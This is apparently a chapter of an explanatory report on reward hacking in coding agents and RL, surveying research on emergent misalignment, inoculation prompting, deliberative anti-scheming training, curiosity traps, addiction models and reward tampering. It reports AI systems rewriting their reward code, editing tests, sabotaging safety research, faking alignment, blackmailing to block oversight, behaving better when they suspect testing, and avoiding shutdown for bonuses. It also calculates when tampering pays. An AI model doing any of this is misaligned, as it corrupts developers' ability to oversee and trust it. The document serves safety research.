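The developer can also set a plan before work starts and have a separate program reject any action outside the current stage. The stages might be reproducing the crash, finding its cause, repairing the date arithmetic and checking other leap years. The agent then can't close the ticket early, but it also can't investigate the date library if the plan didn't include that, so the developer needs some way to revise the plan. If the agent can approve its own revisions, it can change the plan to allow the workaround when that becomes tempting.

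The developer imposes all three locks, and a typical language-model agent would have little reason to choose them itself. If it doesn't discount rewards within an episode, its preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer. As long as it also treats its own estimates as accurate, an extra option can't lower the reward it expects, so it would gain nothing by removing one. The lock limits what such an agent can do but gives it no reason to prefer the repair.

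An agent can correct for its own impatience by removing tempting options in advance, but it will still pursue whatever reward it already has. An agent rewarded only for passing tests might commit itself to finishing a lookup table of the expected answers. A developer who removes options can also block some shortcuts that the reward encourages, because the developer knows things the reward leaves out, such as the fact that deleting a test doesn't show the code works. But the developer has to foresee each shortcut, and the agent still has a reason to look for any that remain.

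## Training and instructing language models to resist shortcuts

A language model can work out the right action and then take a different one. Restricting what a coding agent can do doesn't change this tendency, so developers also try to change the model itself, through further training or by altering its internal calculations while it runs.

### Knowing the answer and choosing something else

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what a model knows and what it does, using a gambling task called a bandit. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. Pressing an untried button may earn less now, but it can reveal a better button to use for the remaining presses.

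A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common version of the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. After 21 presses, a button that averaged a reward of 0.5 over 20 presses scores about 1.05, while one that gave a reward of 0.3 on its only press scores about 2.77. UCB presses the second button next because a single press is weak evidence of its average.

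Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button in only 21% of cases and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%. The paper's introduction gives the latter figure as 64%, but either way the model usually acted against its own correct calculation.

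When they could choose their own method, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only 65% of the ten buttons, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. The smallest model also tended to press the button that appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards.

The team then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose a button, and training reinforced both when the reward was high. Both models' rewards came closer to what always pressing the best button would have earned. The smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons, although it had tried fewer early in training. Adding 1 point for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. This bonus is a form of reward shaping, but the model couldn't collect it in a loop as the bicycle agent did, because each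 button is untried only once.

The simplest remedy was to have the agent press every button once at the start, which brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to the UCB algorithm's performance. The model could evidently use information it already had, but did not sacrifice reward to gather more on its own.

Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in the largest model but trained only the smaller two, so their claim that training narrows the gap rests on indirect evidence. All three are small Gemma 2 models from 2024. The bandit task's reward was also correctly specified, so the results concern impatience and don't show whether the models would resist a shortcut.

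### Steering a model's time preference

Newer and larger models do better on at least one related test. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice of $20,000 in six months or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The leading commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of these cases, though the smaller Claude models did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

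Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, even though the money would arrive years after the deadline. The size of the sum hardly affected its choice, which depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the part of this small model that determines whether it prefers early or late results. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether the model was processing a short-term or a long-term option. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

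A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also tested what affected the choice. They ran the model on two prompts that led to opposite choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the choice moved, a method called activation patching. They also used a faster method that estimates such effects from gradients. Layers 17 to 35 appeared to affect the choice, and one component in layer 24 appeared to matter most. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, a graded representation of time, from seconds to centuries, turned into a preference for either sooner or later.

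The team steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, derived from a probe, to its activations. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% chance of the long-term answer. Reversing the sign pushed the model towards short-term answers. Steering also shifted the model's open-ended writing from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy, or the reverse.

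Writing quality fell at a steering strength of 60, so the most effective setting was close to one that degraded the output. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect is not necessarily the best one to steer.

A study of one small model can show that engineers may be able to locate a time preference and can shift it without retraining, but not that other models store the preference in the same place or that a steered coding agent would finish a 20-step repair. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their own steering evidence suggestive and leave agents that act over many turns to future work. The unsteered model missed deadlines, and a general push towards later rewards could make that mistake more common. A more patient agent can also pursue a flawed reward through longer plans,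 which is why the training method MONA deliberately keeps agents short-sighted.

### What exploitable tasks teach a model

A model trained on tasks it can cheat on may also learn to cheat in other situations. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) with a series of increasingly serious exploits. They first rewarded a model for flattering users' political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, a situation it hadn't met in training. The model rewrote that code in only 45 of 32,768 runs, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that hadn't gone through the series never rewrote the code in 100,000 runs.

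Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a much stronger effect in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents describing reward hacks and then trained it on real coding environments with known weaknesses. Once it had learned to exploit these, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Jan Betley and colleagues had first described this kind of spread, called emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. Those models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

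In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by recognising the test inputs or by exiting before the tests ran, and its instructions included hints about these tricks. In the runs where it learned to hack, it was hacking almost every time by the end.

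The team then tested the model in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one, it could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking the law to gain a larger role. Misconduct rose with hacking, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

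Others have found a weaker link between reward hacking and wider misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters and learned to hack consistently, but misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. Nobody has yet established which features of the model or the training determine whether learning to hack leads to wider misconduct.

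### Asking for the hack in order to prevent it

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to limit the spread: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. In the last method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

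In Jose and Stastny's version, the added text told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that never learned to. In a coding agent, this use of inoculation would prevent behavior such as the blackmail, but not the one-line calendar trick.

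Inoculation can also reduce the hacking itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They added an instruction to the training prompts, such as a request for code that would pass the given test and fail on everything else. When later asked for code without that instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

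The likely reason is that training changes a model most when it gave the training example a low probability. Suppose a model chooses between a repair and a trick. Each time it trains on an example of the trick, its preference shifts towards the trick in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gave the trick. Without an instruction to use the trick, p might be 0.02, so 1 − p is 0.98. With the instruction, p might be 0.9, so 1 − p is only 0.1. Training then does little to make the model more inclined to cheat in general, because the instruction already makes the trick likely.

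Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give this explanation, and some evidence for it, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In another experiment, they taught a smaller model to associate invented characters with particular ways of writing. An inoculation prompt that depended on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it.

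Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. Across four tests, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction, as happened with Qwen 2. Wording can also have unpredictable effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery on a mathematics task, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

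A project member gives a slightly different explanation in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work. The original idea was that a model told to hack is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to disobey. The commenter now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on them doesn't strengthen a cheating character.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2% or 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and one prompt that invited the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misconduct. One of these researchers later agreed that low rates and wide error bars made their results hard to interpret.

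### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The main criticism of inoculation is that it may hide misconduct instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of personal details matching Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary questions. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those details. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers once the instruction was removed.

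When the team restored the instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Prompts that shared only a few of its words sometimes had the same effect, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between trained models. For this persona, inoculation made the behaviour rarer under ordinary prompts but more reliable when a prompt triggered it.

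Other ways of cleaning up a model can also leave harmful behaviour that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Training on good examples after the bad ones reduced the problem without eliminating it, and that model also looked safe on the standard questions.

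These experiments mostly trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. It makes those attempts with the inoculation prompt in place, so the prompt has already made them likely. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that general permission to hack works well in that setting, but training on fixed examples needs a prompt that describes the particular hack. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had generated itself. When they restored the exact training prompt, the model gave harmful answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% for a model trained on another model's answers. Milder or opposite prompts produced no harmful answers. However, Qwen3-32B gained no such protection from training on its own answers.

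A prompt's ability to bring back a suppressed behaviour may depend more on the internal state it produces than on its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared activations in Qwen2.5 models and found that prompts were more effective at this when they put the model in a state similar to its state during training. Similarity of wording or meaning was a poorer predictor. This is a correlation, found for two behaviours, but it suggests that developers can't find every trigger by searching for phrases that look like the training prompt.

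Part of the benefit may also come from training with any fixed prompt, regardless of what it asks for. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make what a model learns depend on that prompt being present. The model then stops showing the behaviour when the prompt is removed, and it can lose useful behaviour too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the C# programming language, worked much less well than asking for the hack.

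Several researchers have looked for variations of inoculation prompting that leave fewer triggers for the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the behaviour and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or contradictory prompts. The model may then learn to associate the behaviour only with an actual request for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead tied the behaviour to an invented word before the main training, but prompts that described the situation as a quarantine still raised the misconduct score from 0.21 to 0.51.

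Suppressing a model's bad habit also doesn't teach it the correct behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that had learned to agree with users' false claims about arithmetic, and found that inoculated models rarely went on to give the right answer. Similarly, a coding agent that no longer recognises test dates still needs to know how to fix the date arithmetic.

Developers have less need for inoculation if the training tasks can't be exploited. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one way to make tasks harder to exploit. Xiaomi's coding agents had been finding published fixes for the bugs they were meant to repair, sometimes over the network. The developers removed the leaks and restricted access, then used a separate "hack agent" to look for anything they had missed. They repeated this until the hack agent could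 find no successful exploit, though the tasks may still have contained exploits that it couldn't find.

### Reasoning about the rules before acting

After noticing that the model was inclined to hack, the MiMo developers also trained it on reasoning that contained a mistake and an explicit correction. They wanted to change what the model does when it finds a shortcut, because no developer can remove every shortcut outside training. Instructions can also help, and in one test a single sentence of instruction ended an agent's cheating, but a developer can't be sure that every user will include it.

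OpenAI developed a more systematic version called deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in a December 2024 paper of that name. They gave a model requests and written rules, and had it reason about how the rules applied. A second model, which could also see the rules, selected the best results. The team then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scored the model's answers.

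A coding agent trained this way might learn a rule against writing code for particular test inputs. When it reached the calendar bug, it would recall the rule, recognise that a line written only for 29 February 2024 would break it, and look for the error in the date arithmetic. If it couldn't pass the tests honestly, another rule could require it to report this and stop.

In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the method on covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from a user. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, used 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and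 further experiments showed that this belief reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Teaching a model principles through documents, without practice at applying them, has had less success. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 articles and other texts that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They hoped that training a model on these texts would have the same effect as an inoculation prompt during later training. The trained model described hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that hadn't been trained on the texts.

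The documents did work when they created a new association rather than countering an old one. Jose and Stastny wrote another set describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents became more likely to reason that way about ethics after it learned to hack. They suspect the first set failed because ordinary text had already linked cheating with bad character too firmly. They also cite Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), who found that the effects of early training on documents about good behaviour often disappeared after later training. Both studies used far less text than a company could, so training on more text might work better.

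Jose and Stastny's result is another example of the gap between knowing and doing, since the model's stated view of hacking didn't predict its behaviour after training. Asking a coding agent whether it approves of special-casing test dates could likewise mislead a developer about whether it will do so.

Deliberative training makes that error less likely because it rewards the model's answers as well as teaching it to reason. Guan and colleagues also hid the model's reasoning from the judge in the final stage, so that the model wouldn't learn to write reasoning just to get a higher score. But the judge's score is still a proxy. If the judge were given only the main program, a coding agent could earn full marks by moving its list of test dates into a configuration file.

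## How shortcuts take over the controller

A controller can pursue a proxy with as much planning and persistence as its goal. It may do so because a small reward never runs out, it overestimates the value of some plans, a subgoal replaces the goal, or a fault in the learning signal keeps raising a value estimate that should have stabilized with experience. These problems need different fixes, and raising the discount factor can cause one of them.

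### Side rewards that never run out

Suppose the calendar repair earns the agent 10 points after 20 steps and ends the run. To encourage thorough work, the developer also gives the agent 0.1 points for every step in which it writes a new test. There is always another date to test, so the agent could do this forever. If it can't write tests while working on the repair, the repair is worth 10γ²⁰ and endless testing is worth 0.1/(1 − γ).

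| γ | Repair | Endless testing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.67 | Writes tests |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.00 | Repairs the bug |
| 0.95 | 3.58 | 2.00 | Repairs the bug |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 10.0 | Writes tests |

The repair is the better choice only when γ is between about 0.885 and 0.987. Below that range, the agent discounts the 10 points too heavily for the repair to be worthwhile. Above it, later rewards keep enough of their value that the small ones add up to more than the 10 points. A developer who raised γ to 0.95 to get the agent to choose the repair could bring back the endless testing by raising it further to 0.99.

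A known deadline changes the result. With 500 steps and no discounting, the agent would earn the most reward by writing tests for 480 steps and then repairing the bug, so it would still finish the task, but late.

The blog post *Goal Hijacking* points out that a large enough final reward would always outweigh the side reward, because discounting limits the side reward's total. But the final reward needed grows with the horizon, and at γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed 102 points. The post also describes an agent that earns a bonus for every step it stays active, and therefore avoids completing a task that ends in its shutdown.

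The best-known real case is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It learned to play CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

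OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its runs, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that inferring the reward could also go wrong, because an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, then assume the same in a setting where the consequences are more serious.

Curiosity bonuses can trap an agent in a similar way. They reward it for reaching situations it can't yet predict, which helps when the real reward is rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with curiosity as the only reward. One version still scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, it tried to stay alive because losing reset the bricks to a pattern it could already predict.

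That success depended on the games, where surprising events often lie on the way to a high score. Burda and colleagues also found that an agent that controlled a source of randomness could reward itself without making progress. They demonstrated this in a maze with a television that the agent controlled. An agent can't learn to predict random pictures, so the bonus for watching them never fades. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such an agent as standing still in front of the screen.

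### Limiting the side reward

The most direct fix is to shrink the bonus for a particular test each time the agent repeats it. If the bonus starts at 0.1 and halves with each repetition, the total never exceeds 0.2. But the bonus has to shrink fast enough. If it is instead divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, the undiscounted total still passes 10 points after about 2,600 repetitions. Neither rule helps if the agent can always write a new test. A bonus can also run out too early and leave the agent without guidance before it has found the goal.

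*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding a curious agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction errors, so that it gets no reward from noise it can't learn to predict. Another method still rewards prediction errors, but only about things the agent can affect. An ordinary television then no longer attracts the agent, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this method fails when the agent has a remote control.

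Even a good exploration bonus may help little where such traps exist. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several exploration methods in a maze where the agent could watch a noisy television at any time. Only one did better than an agent with no bonus, scoring 0.9 against 0.85.

The developer can also keep separate value estimates for the goal and the side reward. If the controller then adds them up, its choice stays the same, because 8.18 is still less than 10.0. Separate estimates help if the controller treats them differently, for example by using a γ of 0.99 for the repair and 0.95 for the tests. The repair is then worth 8.18 and the tests only 2.00.

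*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) gives exploration its own policy. In its test, one corridor held apples worth 0.05 each near the agent's starting point, and the other ended in a single reward of 1. The apples couldn't distract the agent while the exploring policy was in charge, and the other policy learned from what the exploring policy found. This was the only method tested that learned to reach the large reward in every run. The apples were part of the task's own reward, so the experiment shows that a separate policy can get past a nearby distraction, but it doesn't show that one can resist an endless bonus.

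*Goal Hijacking* also suggests constraining the agent to stay close to a policy trained without any bonus while it maximises the goal's reward. But developers add bonuses mainly when an agent can't find the goal without them. If the bonus-free policy never found the goal, the constraint could keep the new agent from finding it too.

### Plans that look better than they are

A controller can also go wrong when the reward is correct, because it chooses between plans by their estimated values. Suppose it considers 100 plans, each worth 1.0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the controller picks the highest. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.5, so the chosen plan looks worth about 1.5. The figure would be about 1.3 with ten plans and 1.65 with 1,000.

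The error does no harm while all the plans are equally good. It matters when the controller must choose between a familiar repair, which it correctly values at 1.2, and unfamiliar plans worth 1.0 each. The controller makes the wrong choice 16% of the time when there is one unfamiliar plan, 82% of the time when there are ten, and almost always when there are 100. Considering more plans can therefore lead the controller to choose a worse one.

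Experience can correct this, but slowly. About 16 of the 100 plans look better than the repair by chance, so the agent might try all of them before it settles on the repair. If it learns from a fixed set of records, or the results arrive after training ends, it may never discover the mistake. TD learning also passes an inflated value back to earlier states, which draws the agent towards the bad plan from further away.

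Pessimistic estimates reduce the problem. If the controller subtracts two standard deviations, or 0.4, from its estimate for every unfamiliar plan, the best of the 100 scores about 1.1, and the controller usually chooses the repair instead. But it would also reject a new repair worth 1.5 about 70% of the time. The method also requires an estimate of how large the controller's errors are. Developers often get one by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but this doesn't detect errors the networks share.

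Double Q-learning, introduced by Hado van Hasselt in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose the plan and another to estimate its value. If the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate of the chosen plan averages its true value of 1.0. Networks trained on the same data may not have independent enough errors for this to work fully.

A limit on optimisation restricts how hard the agent can search for high scores. Wang and colleagues give the usual version for language models, which learn from a reward model that predicts human judgements. Training maximises

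E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the average predicted score, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β is the price of moving. Suppose the original model would choose each of the 100 plans equally often. Always choosing the same one gives a KL of ln 100, or 4.6. With β at 0.2 this costs 0.92 points, more than the apparent gain of 0.5, so the agent keeps using a mixture of plans.

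The limit matters more when errors aren't random. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where superficial features of quality dominate the score. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps answers closer to familiar ones. However, the penalty is the same whether the move is a real improvement or exploits an error, and it doesn't protect against a shortcut the original model already used.

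### Subgoals that replace the goal

A subgoal is useful as long as reaching it leads to the goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end of the level. The reward for the coin was correct throughout training, but an agent would have earned it whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level.

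Animals can also keep taking a step after it has lost its purpose. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with a substance that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training continue because they act on a stored value for pressing it that doesn't depend on the food.

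A controller that learns by TD also stores values. If it has often earned a reward after reproducing a crash, it may keep reproducing crashes after users no longer need them fixed, until enough unrewarded runs lower that value. A controller that recalculated each subgoal's value from the current goal would stop at once, but this takes more computation, and the controller must predict correctly where each subgoal leads.

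A separate worker can satisfy the manager's measure without doing anything useful. In the earlier example, the manager gave the worker half a point for a test that reproduced the calendar crash. If the manager checks only that a new test fails, the worker could write one that fails whatever the program does. With the worker's γ of 0.8, a test that reproduces the crash after five steps is worth 0.16 points to it, while a test that always fails, written in one step, is worth 0.40. Hiding the task's reward from the worker kept it from taking the workaround, but here it makes the problem worse because the worker gains nothing from a successful repair.

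A manager that still learns from real repairs will eventually learn that failing tests don't lead to them. It may then stop assigning tests and lose a useful subgoal because of how it measured success. If the manager's own reward also comes from completed subgoals, nothing corrects it, and the agent completes its plan without fixing the bug.

A stricter measure would reward the worker only if the test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A test that always fails would then receive no reward. But the worker must wait for the repair before it is rewarded, which brings back some of the delay that subgoals were supposed to remove. The worker could also write a test that checks whether the file has changed instead of whether the code handles 29 February correctly.

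Varying the training levels, for instance by placing the coin somewhere different in each one, can help separate a subgoal from the goal, but the developer has to think of the right variation. A language-model agent can also depart gradually from its goal over a long run, which is called goal drift.

### A signal that learning can't cancel

An inflated value normally falls once the agent sees the real result. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs prevent this correction. Brain cells that release dopamine respond to an unexpected reward but stop once a cue reliably predicts it. Their activity resembles the TD error, which falls to zero when the agent's estimates are right. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, no matter how well the user predicted its effects.

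Suppose an agent spends time d in state s, then enters state s′ and receives reward R. In Redish's model, a drug that adds a dopamine surge D changes the TD error, δ, to

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

Inside the braces, the first value is the ordinary error plus D.

Learning runs away because the maximum keeps the error from falling below D, as Dezfouli et al. (2009) also describe. If D were added without the maximum, then with no discounting and no later rewards, V(s) would settle at R + D, just as it would for a slightly larger reward.

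Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.5, once the drug's value reaches 1, each dose adds 0.0125, so it takes 80 more doses to reach 2. A competing reward worth 2 would be more attractive than the drug only until then. This fits his suggestion that payments for not taking a drug should work best early on. As the cost rose, his simulated agents cut back on drugs about half as steeply as on natural rewards.

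He thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain would grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

The model's clearest prediction was that blocking would not occur with drugs. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer produces an error. A drug should always produce an error, so the animal should keep learning about the tone. But Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that blocking did occur in rats with cocaine. In 2010, Marks and colleagues tested rats on two levers that gave equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would still gain value, but the results did not match this prediction.

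Redish replies that only some animals become addicted. He cites a 2014 study by Jaffe and colleagues in which all the rats showed blocking for food and most showed it for nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed no blocking for it, which is what his model predicts for addicted animals. This reply narrows his 2004 claim, because the model now describes only a minority of animals.

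*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* raises another difficulty, which is that rats usually choose saccharin over cocaine even though cocaine raises dopamine much more. Rats do work harder for cocaine when they press a lever repeatedly for one reward, and Redish suggests that this may involve a different decision system from choosing directly between levers.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) presents a model that is compatible with blocking. The model has several levels, from abstract plans down to movements, and each level learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a fixed amount to its own value at every step down, but the error has no minimum, so the values eventually settle. In the paper's simulation, a reward worth 10 comes with a punishment of 16. If the drug's value is therefore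 −6 at the top level and rises by 2 at each of four lower levels, it is +2 at the lowest level.

The level with the most certain estimates controls behaviour, and with practice a lower level's estimates become the most certain. The agent then seeks the drug even though its most abstract level correctly rates the drug as not worth seeking. The drug bypasses this top-level controller without distorting its estimates, so improving those estimates would not help unless the controller also regained control of behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin tested this only in simulation, and their main graphs each show a single simulated animal.

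### How far the addiction model applies to machines

Ordinary reinforcement learning software has no equivalent of the drug's surge. If a developer adds a constant bonus to a reward, the agent's estimates rise to include it and the prediction error returns to zero. To reproduce Redish's model, a program would have to add a term after comparing the result with the estimate, then prevent the total from falling below that term. A programmer could do this by mistake but should be able to detect it, because the prediction error would stay positive for an outcome the agent had seen thousands of times.

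Removing the term is the proper repair, and capping stored values is a weaker one. If no run can earn more than 10 points, the program can refuse to store any value above 10. This stops the growth, but the faulty action could still reach the cap and look as good as the best real plan. An agent that can edit the code that calculates its reward could also create such a signal itself, which would be reward tampering.

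*Disordered gambling* raises a similar objection about people, because the model relies on a chemical acting from outside and gambling involves none. Redish describes a different model for gambling, which he and his colleagues published in 2007. In it, a win raises the value of the current situation, but after a loss the agent decides that it was in a different situation. Losses therefore don't fully lower the value that led it to gamble.

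This model may suit language-model agents better, because many of them keep notes between tasks. Suppose a workaround succeeds in three of ten attempts and earns 1 point each time it succeeds. An agent that recorded the successes under "date bugs" and explained away each failure as a special case would expect 1 point from the next attempt instead of 0.3. To prevent this, the developer could make the agent record every result under the category it was using when it chose the workaround. But some failures do belong in a new category, and this rule would make those harder to learn from. The comparison is only a hypothesis, since the 2007 model simulated gamblers, not agents that take notes.

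### When capture is reward hacking

Capture is reward hacking when the agent collects a high reward and still fails at the job. The boat and the coding agent that writes tests forever are both examples. *Goal Hijacking* reserves "reward hacking" for flawed proxies and treats a side reward that works as intended but crowds out the goal as a separate problem. But the agent maximises the sum of the side reward and the goal's reward, and that sum is a flawed proxy even if each part does what the developer intended.

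An agent that pursues overestimated plans has a different fault, because it earns less of the given reward than it could. The same is true of the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and of a program with Redish's error term. Correcting the reward wouldn't help any of them, because the reward was already correct. If the mistaken estimate is itself the reward, as when a language model exploits errors in a reward model, then the agent is reward hacking. The worker that writes an empty test is also hacking the reward its manager set, even if the agent as a whole earns nothing for the task.

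A developer can often tell a faulty reward from faulty reward estimates by comparing the reward an agent predicted with the reward it received. If the agent received a high reward for bad work, the reward needs fixing. If it kept predicting far more reward than it received, the estimates need fixing. When both are wrong, fixing only the estimates can make matters worse, because the agent will then predict more accurately which shortcut yields the most reward.

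## When looking further ahead makes reward hacking worse

Some shortcuts need a long stretch of preparation that brings no reward, so an agent that heavily discounts future rewards never takes them. Reward tampering is often one of these. Before an agent can change the program that calculates its reward, it may have to find that program, get permission to edit it and check that the edit works. A higher γ makes this preparation worthwhile, just as it makes a slow repair worthwhile. Several methods try to remove the agent's incentive to tamper, and MONA does this by deliberately keeping its training short-sighted.

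### Tampering as an investment

Suppose a coding agent earns 0.6 points per step for honest work. It could instead spend 50 steps breaking into the program that records its score, earning nothing, and then receive the maximum of 1 point per step for ever. Honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Tampering is worth γ⁵⁰/(1 − γ), because its rewards start 50 steps late. The agent therefore tampers when

γ⁵⁰ > 0.6

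which means when γ exceeds 0.6^(1/50), or about 0.990. The 20-step calendar repair needed a γ of only 0.947 to beat the workaround. Between the two figures, the agent is patient enough to repair the bug but too impatient to tamper.

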